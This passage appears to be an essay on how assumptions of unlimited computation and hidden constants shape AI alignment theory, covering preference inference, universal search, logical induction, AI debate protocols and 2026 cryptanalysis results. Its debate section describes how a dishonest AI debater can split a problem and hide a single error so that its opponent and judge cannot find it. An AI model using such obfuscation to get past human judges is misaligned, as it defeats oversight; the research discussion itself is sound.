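Unlimited computation may also not be enough to work out what people want. One approach to alignment is to have an AI observe people, infer their preferences and act on them. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano supposes that the AI has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He considered even this simplified problem wide open.

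An AI that predicts a person perfectly can imitate them, but to do better than them, it has to identify which of their choices were mistakes. The usual way to improve a model is to make it more accurate, which doesn't help here because its predictions are already perfect. Simple assumptions about error, such as random noise around the best choice, can work for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. People don't mean reproductive success when they talk about their preferences, though it may be the most principled answer to what a human brain optimises.

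As in ELK-unlimited, an unlimited search finds many candidates that fit the data, and the data does not determine which is right.

### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give an example from poker in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Alice has two kings, and the cards shared by all players are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare hands.

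Perhaps Alice wants money. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold beats her, so calling is an excellent bet. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she judges his hand by his confidence, she may think it 90% likely that he has the tens, and then calling is also the best choice. Suppose that calling wins or loses $100 and folding counts as zero.

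| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she gives Bob of winning | 1/990 | 90% |
| Value of $100 going to Alice | +100 | −100 |
| Expected value of calling | about +99.8 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = +80 |

The two sets of preferences are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action. We can distinguish them by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on that knowledge. The theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is always necessary.

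Let R be a reward function, which says how much a person values each action in each situation. Let p be a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, including whatever biases the person has. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any R at all, some planner does this, since a planner could ignore R and always produce π. And for every pair that works, there is an opposite pair. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

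(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and consistently choose what they like least. Both explanations fit every choice the person would make in any situation, so observing more choices cannot show which is correct.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the second one, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) only requires adding two minus signs, so the opposite explanation is almost exactly as simple. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and does whatever π prescribes. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and this one adds almost nothing to that.

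A reasonable explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe each bias, including details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their results also require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is a single symbol.

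Counting running time does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The hypothesis that the person wants nothing still scores well, because computing the person's behaviour under it takes no longer than running the policy π once.

One way out is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that can't be derived from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. Another approach is to examine the decision procedure in Alice's brain. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she wants money. But this requires knowing which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, which raises the same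 problems as reading a fact from a network's activations.

One such assumption is that people can only plan so far. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a person as a planner who searches a little, acts and then plans again. Their system can infer what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. A chess player who misses a win twelve moves ahead still counts as wanting to win, because nobody expects a person to search that far. Here a limit on the person's computation, rather than the AI's, helps to solve the problem.

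### The case for limits from the start

The chess example may be unusually favourable to unbounded analysis, because practical chess programs search the same tree as Shannon's ideal one. Practical sorting programs work differently from the simplest unbounded one, which would try every possible order of a list until it found one that was sorted. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Merge sort, a practical method, splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, which takes fewer than 100 comparisons for 20 items. Trying every order shows that a computer can sort, but the idea of merging appears nowhere in that method.

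Some commenters on Soares's post for MIRI made this kind of objection. Jacob Cannell compared the diamond problem to simulating an infinite universe. A practical simulation, like those in some computer games, calculates only what the player can see, so the computation it needs does not depend on the size of the universe. Someone who starts with unlimited computation may never think of this. Another commenter argued that the problem of finding carbon atoms in a changing model of the world comes from imagining an agent like AIXI, which can replace its other models with a single true one. A limited agent would keep several models and switch between them, so its designers would need to keep the concept of carbon matched across those models.

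Soares replied that an agent with too much computing power can always leave some of it unused. He also cited the 1970s, when programmers built expert systems from large collections of special rules and could have concluded that reasoning under uncertainty was too messy for theory. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayes nets, and these replaced many of the rules. Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, and that neural networks were the first method to replace them almost everywhere.

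Later events have favoured Cannell's view of how people would build capable AI, since today's leading systems are large neural networks. This does not refute Soares's main claim, which was about what developers need to know before they can trust such a system. But it weakens the claim that someone who cannot solve a problem by brute force isn't ready to solve it in practice, because training can produce a system that does a task even though nobody could have written down how to do it.

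A stronger objection is that limited reasoning can itself be the problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that standard probability theory, like standard epistemic logic, assumes logical omniscience, so it cannot describe someone who knows exactly how a machine works but has not had time to work out what it will do. This problem cannot be posed for an unlimited computer, but MIRI's agenda included it under the name of logical uncertainty, and MIRI later answered it with logical induction.

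A commenter on Soares's post wanted to go further and state safety properties in terms of an agent's resources. For example, one might prove that an agent becomes less certain of its goals at a known rate as its computing power grows, and so acts more cautiously until it receives more training. The commenter also thought that paradoxes about agents reasoning about each other arise partly from assuming unlimited resources, and would be easier to handle if every agent had a definite limit.

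Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is between the two positions. It aims to prove that an agent's regret becomes small after a reasonable amount of experience, where regret is the reward the agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Learning from limited data is therefore part of the problem from the beginning. Efficient computation is also a goal, but individual results may leave it for later.

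This standard rules out AIXI's unrestricted list of environments. Hutter described two environments in which the first action decides whether all future rewards are good or bad. The good first action in one is the bad one in the other, so no agent can guarantee low regret in both, however much it computes. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory also allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so an agent does not need a complete model of a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter mention a version of this theory as a more extreme departure from AIXI than the ones they study.

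### Order of work and what counts as a solution

Soares and Cannell both accept that a practical system will rely on approximations. Much of their disagreement is about the order of work. Soares expects an unbounded solution to reveal the concepts that a good approximation needs, while Cannell expects it to direct attention to the wrong ones. Results could settle the disagreement separately for each problem, as they did for chess and sorting.

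The disagreement over logical uncertainty and agents that are part of the world is about what counts as a solution. A method that computes everything does not solve the problem if the task is to explain how an agent can reason about something it cannot fully compute. Yudkowsky accepts this when he rejects exact simulation of a successor. Reflective AIXI is a less clear case because it allows agents to reason about agents as powerful as themselves but leaves out the limits of real agents.

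Christiano's problem does not fit either description. Limiting the AI's computation would not help it choose between opposite preferences that explain the same behaviour. Researchers can get a definite answer by adding assumptions about how humans plan, but they have to justify those assumptions by something other than how well they predict behaviour.

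## When the constants matter more than the growth rate

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, is impractical because of a factor of 2^l. The same factor appears in universal search, a method published by Leonid Levin in 1973 that is as fast as any other up to a constant factor.

### Universal search

Levin's method is for problems whose answers are easy to check. Given x, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x, where g is quick to compute. In factoring, for example, x might be 1591, y a pair of numbers greater than 1, and g multiplication. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a search that runs every possible program in parallel, checks each output with g and stops at the first correct one. A program of l bits gets a 2^(−l) share of the computing time.

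Suppose one of these programs would find and check the answer in t steps if it ran alone. After the search has taken N steps in total, that program has had N/2^l of them, so it finishes by the time N reaches 2^l·t:

time of the search ≤ 2^l · t.

The shares must shrink this quickly because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on x, so in O notation universal search is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered it. If P = NP, universal search already finds, in polynomial time, the short proofs that Gödel asked about, whenever they exist.

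A 1,000-bit program is only about 125 characters of text, but it gives a factor of about 10^301, as it does for AIXItl. Even a 100-bit program gives a factor of about 10^30.

A simpler version of the search, called SIMPLE, numbers the programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second step of those left over, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, so program k gets one step in 2^k. If the list goes from short programs to long ones, a 1,000-bit program is numbered about 2^1000, and its slowdown factor is about 2^(2^1000), which has roughly 3 × 10^300 digits. Hutter points out that SIMPLE still has the same growth rate as a version with better scheduling. The better version is itself a program on SIMPLE's list, so SIMPLE is slower by at most a constant factor. He still recommends the better version, "because also constants matter".

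Researchers have used Levin search successfully on some difficult machine learning problems, presumably ones that short programs could solve.

### A factor of five and an enormous added term

Hutter wanted to get rid of the large factor. His algorithm, M, receives a specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it. Let p be any other program that provably gives the same answers, and let t_p(x) be a provable limit on its running time for the input x. Then

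time of M on x ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know p beforehand, because M looks for it. M divides its time between three jobs:

- 10% goes on reading through all possible proofs, to find ones which show that some program is correct and keeps within some time limit.
- 10% goes on calculating those time limits for the input x.
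- 80% goes on running the program with the lowest limit so far, for 1 step, then again from the start for 2 steps, then 4, then 8.

The factor of 5 comes from the last job. The final attempt may take up to twice as long as necessary, and the earlier attempts together take about as long again, for a total of up to 4·t_p(x) steps. Since this job gets only 80% of the time, M takes up to 5·t_p(x) steps.

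The added constant c_p comes from reading proofs. If the shortest suitable proof has L bits, M may have to read all the shorter ones before it. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) proofs of up to L bits, and checking one takes on the order of L² steps. Allowing for the 10% share and for delays in the other jobs, Hutter gets

c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²).

A 10,000-bit proof is about 1,250 characters, less than a page. For a proof of that length, c_p is about 10^3020, even if the constant inside O(L²) is only 1.

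Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes on the order of n^2.81. M would match Strassen's method to within a factor of 5, plus the added terms. But if the proof had 10,000 bits, n^2.81 would exceed c_p only when n had more than a thousand digits. For any matrix that a computer could store, M would spend almost all its time searching through proofs.

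Later summaries can omit this information. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) states the full bound, then concludes that M runs in time O(t_p), "save for a factor of 5". This conclusion mentions the 5, which O notation would have hidden anyway, but omits the term that determines whether anyone can use M.

The factor d_p is 40 × 2^(l + m), where l is the length of p and m is the length of the program that calculates p's time limit. This does little harm if the limit is quick to calculate. If no such limit is known, M can use the program's actual running time as the limit, but the bound then becomes (5 + d_p) times that running time, so the exponential factor applies to the whole running time. M also ignores fast programs that nobody can prove correct. Some restriction like this is necessary, because Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program.

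Hutter suggests ways to reduce the constants. If M solves many instances of the same problem, it can keep its list of proofs and incur most of c_p only once. A good theorem prover could also replace the search through every possible proof. Still, he presents the result partly as a warning about O notation, in which 10^42 is O(1).

### Guarantees with no date

MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty has a more basic problem, because nobody can calculate when its guarantees start to apply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises these probabilities daily as a slow theorem prover supplies proved facts. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If a share in φ costs 30 cents and a share in "not φ" costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents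 and be certain of receiving $1. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit, meaning that none can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

This definition implies that the price of each sentence converges to a limit and that the limits are logically consistent. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If a program can quickly list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., the price of φ_n on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are very long. The price of the claim that the nth digit of π is a 7 approaches 10 cents, provided no efficient strategy can predict the digits.

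The polynomial limit applies only to the traders, not to the inductor. On day n, the published algorithm combines the first n strategies on a list of all polynomial-time strategies into one trader. It then goes through possible price lists until it finds one at which this trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If the trader deals in 100 sentences, and prices in whole cents are precise enough, there are 101^100 possible lists, or about 10^200. The precision required also increases every day.

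Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the strategies and prices, and they later call it "abysmal".

There is no general way to calculate how soon a logical inductor becomes confident of a theorem. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every theorem and every tolerance ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Anyone could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price is ever at or below 1 − ε after the day the formula gives. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will eventually find a proof. If it is not, its price settles below 1, so the check will eventually find such a price. Since Church and Turing showed that no procedure can decide provability for every sentence, no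 such formula exists for any logical inductor, however efficient. There may still be useful bounds for particular sentences.

Changing the prices on any finite number of days also doesn't affect whether the definition holds. A logical inductor could set nonsensical prices for the first 10^100 days and still have every property the theory guarantees.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis and cannot run on any computer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Solomonoff's theory nevertheless led to ensemble methods, which combine many predictors and work well in practice. On this view, the polynomial limit is mostly a convenience. The LessWrong post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls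 the limit "rather arbitrary" and notes that one could allow the traders exponential time instead.

### Reading a bound relative to a model

The example model again uses T = 10^12 operations per answer, on hardware that performs 10^15 operations a second. The table compares 2T and T^2 with two bounds in between.

| Bound | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2T | 2 × 10^12 | 2 milliseconds |
| T·log₂T, about 40T | 4 × 10^13 | 40 milliseconds |
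| T^1.5 | 10^18 | 17 minutes |
| T² | 10^24 | 32 years |

A requirement of "polynomial time" allows all four. Even one extra factor can be too much, such as the factor of |θ| that ARC expects for checkable explanations. Constants can also make the method with the better growth rate the slower one. A method that takes 1000·T operations grows more slowly than one that takes T·log₂T, but at this size it takes 25 times as many operations. It takes fewer only once log₂T exceeds 1000, at about T = 10^301.

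Debate protocols show how much such statements leave unspecified. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who could not solve the problem alone. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the original 2018 proposal assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation, so it did not matter how much the honest debater needed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets limits for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should not need much more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of questions humans are asked should stay constant however long the computation is.

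If solving the problem takes T operations, a developer could probably run an honest debater that uses T·log₂T, but not one that uses T². The paper states its goal as "not much more" without setting a limit. The number of questions people must answer matters just as much, even when it is constant. In the paper's example, people check a few sentences of a contract, however long the contract is. At a minute each, ten sentences take ten minutes, while a million would take over eight years of full-time work, though both numbers are constants. The protocols also cover human judgements that vary at random, which may require asking the same question repeatedly. If people say yes about half the time, estimating the rate with a typical error of one percentage point takes roughly 2,500 answers, regardless of T.

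*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with a case where the honest debater would need an enormous amount of computation. A dishonest debater can split a problem into q parts and answer only one of them wrongly, so that neither debater can find the error. For example, it could claim that a huge composite number is prime because it has no divisor in any of q ranges. To find the false claim, the opponent would have to find a factor. In the new protocol, the opponent instead gives a probability that each answer is right, and the aim is for an honest debater to need about as much computation as a dishonest one. The honest debater's requirement therefore depends on how much computation its opponent uses. If the dishonest debater uses T² operations, the honest one may have to use about as many.

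This paper gives one exact figure. If the dishonest debater hides an error again in the next round, the opponent's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, that is at most 0.01 for each, or 0.1 in total. If the opponent had to learn the probabilities from random examples, reducing the error to 1/q² would take on the order of q⁴ examples, which is 10,000 for ten parts and 10^12 for a thousand.

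### A much better attack that nobody can run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some problems in lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and several problems about lattices seem to be hard even for quantum computers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for encryption and digital signatures, rely on lattices made of k components of size n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had consulted, gives the attack's running time as

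n^(poly(k)·log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k this is n^(O(log n)), or quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2^n.

In both standards n is 256. If the constant hidden in O(log n) were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, or about 2 × 10^19. Because the constant multiplies the exponent, a constant of 10 would raise this to 2^640. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards, so the hidden constant must be well above 15, ignoring less important factors. For these standards, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

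The growth rate describes how the attack's running time changes as n increases, but designers make ML-KEM and ML-DSA more secure by increasing k and leaving n at 256. The running time is exponential in a polynomial of k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Aaronson writes that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on k. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) says that the components of all the standardised lattice schemes have size 256, 512 or 1,024, which is much too small for the attack, and advises users to do nothing for now.

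An attack that is faster for large n may still be useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(20·log₂n). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. They take the same number of steps, about 2^3200, when n is about 6,400. Above that size the new attack is faster, but nobody could run either.

Another 2026 result has an even less informative growth rate. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves a basic problem of lattice cryptography in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). This is subexponential because ln ln n grows without limit, but ln ln n is only about 1.8 at n = 512 and does not double until n is about 10^17. At any realistic size, the constant hidden in Θ affects the running time far more than the growth of ln ln n does.

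### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation in a neural network, so a faster method could matter to AI developers. Between Strassen's result and 2024, researchers lowered the exponent in its running time from 2.81 to about 2.371, and many expected it to reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two AI-generated proofs from OpenAI, one in October that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and one in November that it is no lower.

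Hutter wrote in 2002 that if anyone found a matrix multiplication method that takes on the order of n²·log n operations, his algorithm M would match it to within a factor of 5. The November proof rules out such a method. But the October proof implies that M, as he described it then, multiplies matrices with an exponent arbitrarily close to 2.25 for large enough n.

The lower bound has an explicit constant. For every n of at least 2, a method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices this is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the ordinary method, so no method can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of about 360. For n below about 625, the new bound is weaker than Markus Bläser's earlier lower bound of about 2.5n².

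The upper bound's growth rate alone doesn't show when the method becomes worthwhile. Suppose the method takes C·n^2.25 operations for matrices with n rows and columns, while the ordinary method takes about 2n³. At n = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the new method is faster only if C is below 1,024. If C were two million, it would be faster only above n = 10^8, where a single matrix has 10^16 entries. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

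### Exact bounds in cryptography

Cryptographers often need to know how long a particular key will stay safe, which they cannot determine from a growth rate alone. Under an asymptotic definition, a scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible chance of success once the key is long enough. The theorem about hidden backdoors is also asymptotic, so it gives no figure for any particular network. In concrete security, a scheme is instead (t, ε)-secure if no attacker can succeed with probability above ε in at most t steps. For instance, an attacker who guesses 2^64 different values of a 128-bit key has a 2^(−64) chance of finding it.

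This way of writing bounds also shows how much a proof loses. Most security proofs turn an attacker on the scheme into a method for solving some hard problem. Suppose the method takes twice as long as the attacker and its chance of success is lower by a factor of q, the number of messages signed with one key. Suppose also that nobody can solve the problem in 2^100 steps with probability above 2^(−60). If q is 2^30, an attacker that takes 2^99 steps succeeds with probability at most 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. If q is 2^60, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Both losses are acceptable in an asymptotic proof, since each is only a factor of q.

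Exact figures also show improvements that a growth rate does not. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that the US standards agency was considering. The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated computation needed to attack each of HAWK's three sizes, counted in logic gates for the larger two.

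| Version | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 × 10^12 times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so its usual classification is the same, but if each unit of work takes a nanosecond, the time to break HAWK-256 falls from 585 years to under five minutes. The two larger versions are still impractical to break. According to CyberScoop, HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its strength, which would remove much of its appeal. The attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA had a far better growth rate but did not reduce their security at current sizes.

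A bound for a debate protocol could take the same form. For a problem that takes 10^12 operations to solve, it might guarantee that the honest debater uses at most 4 × 10^13 operations, that the judge asks people at most 100 questions, and that a dishonest debater with 10^20 operations wins at most 1% of the time. A developer could compare these numbers with a budget. A single experiment could also refute the bound, which is impossible for a claim that only covers problems above some unspecified size.

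### What growth rates are good for

Concrete figures go out of date. The estimates for HAWK were based on the best known attack, and they changed when Anthropic found a better one. The number of steps also depends on what counts as a step, so a figure for one kind of machine may not apply to another.

Growth rates mostly stay the same when the hardware changes. If computers become a thousand times faster, a method that takes 2^n steps can handle only about ten more bits in the same time, while one that takes n² steps can handle problems about 32 times larger. Neither prediction requires any knowledge of the hardware. Quantum computers are the main exception, because they can factor numbers in polynomial time and no known method for ordinary computers can. This is why cryptographers are moving to lattices.

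Constants also tend to shrink once somebody shows that a better growth rate is possible. Strassen's original method takes about 7·n^2.81 operations, counting additions. Shmuel Winograd soon reduced the 7 to 6, and Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz reduced it to 5 in 2017. Even these small reductions greatly lower the matrix size at which the method needs fewer operations than the ordinary method's 2n³.

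| Leading constant | Crossover, by number of operations |
|---|---|
| 7 | n ≈ 670 |
| 6 | n ≈ 300 |
| 5 | n ≈ 120 |

The crossover is sensitive to the constants because the two exponents are so close. Real crossovers are higher because moving data in memory also takes time. Still, Hutter was probably too pessimistic in citing Strassen's method as an algorithm whose constant makes it slower at every practical size. Researchers are still working on these constants, as in *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Yu, 2025).

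Similar work has begun on the exponent of 9/4. Within weeks of OpenAI's October proof, Rafael Pass had found a constructive one, and Shpilka (2026) had written out a method in full in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Researchers need a full method before they can improve its constant. Nobody can run the lattice attack today, but CIRG likewise expects researchers to improve it soon. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can and standards bodies to prepare alternatives. Anthropic itself said that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes.

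The factor in universal search seems less likely to shrink in this way. It comes from giving some time to every program, so reducing it requires a good guess about which programs to try. A search guided by such guesses loses its guarantee for the programs it neglects. Hutter ended his paper by asking whether searching for asymptotically fastest programs would typically lead to programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. His examples suggested slow ones, though he allowed that this might only reflect "our inability to do better".
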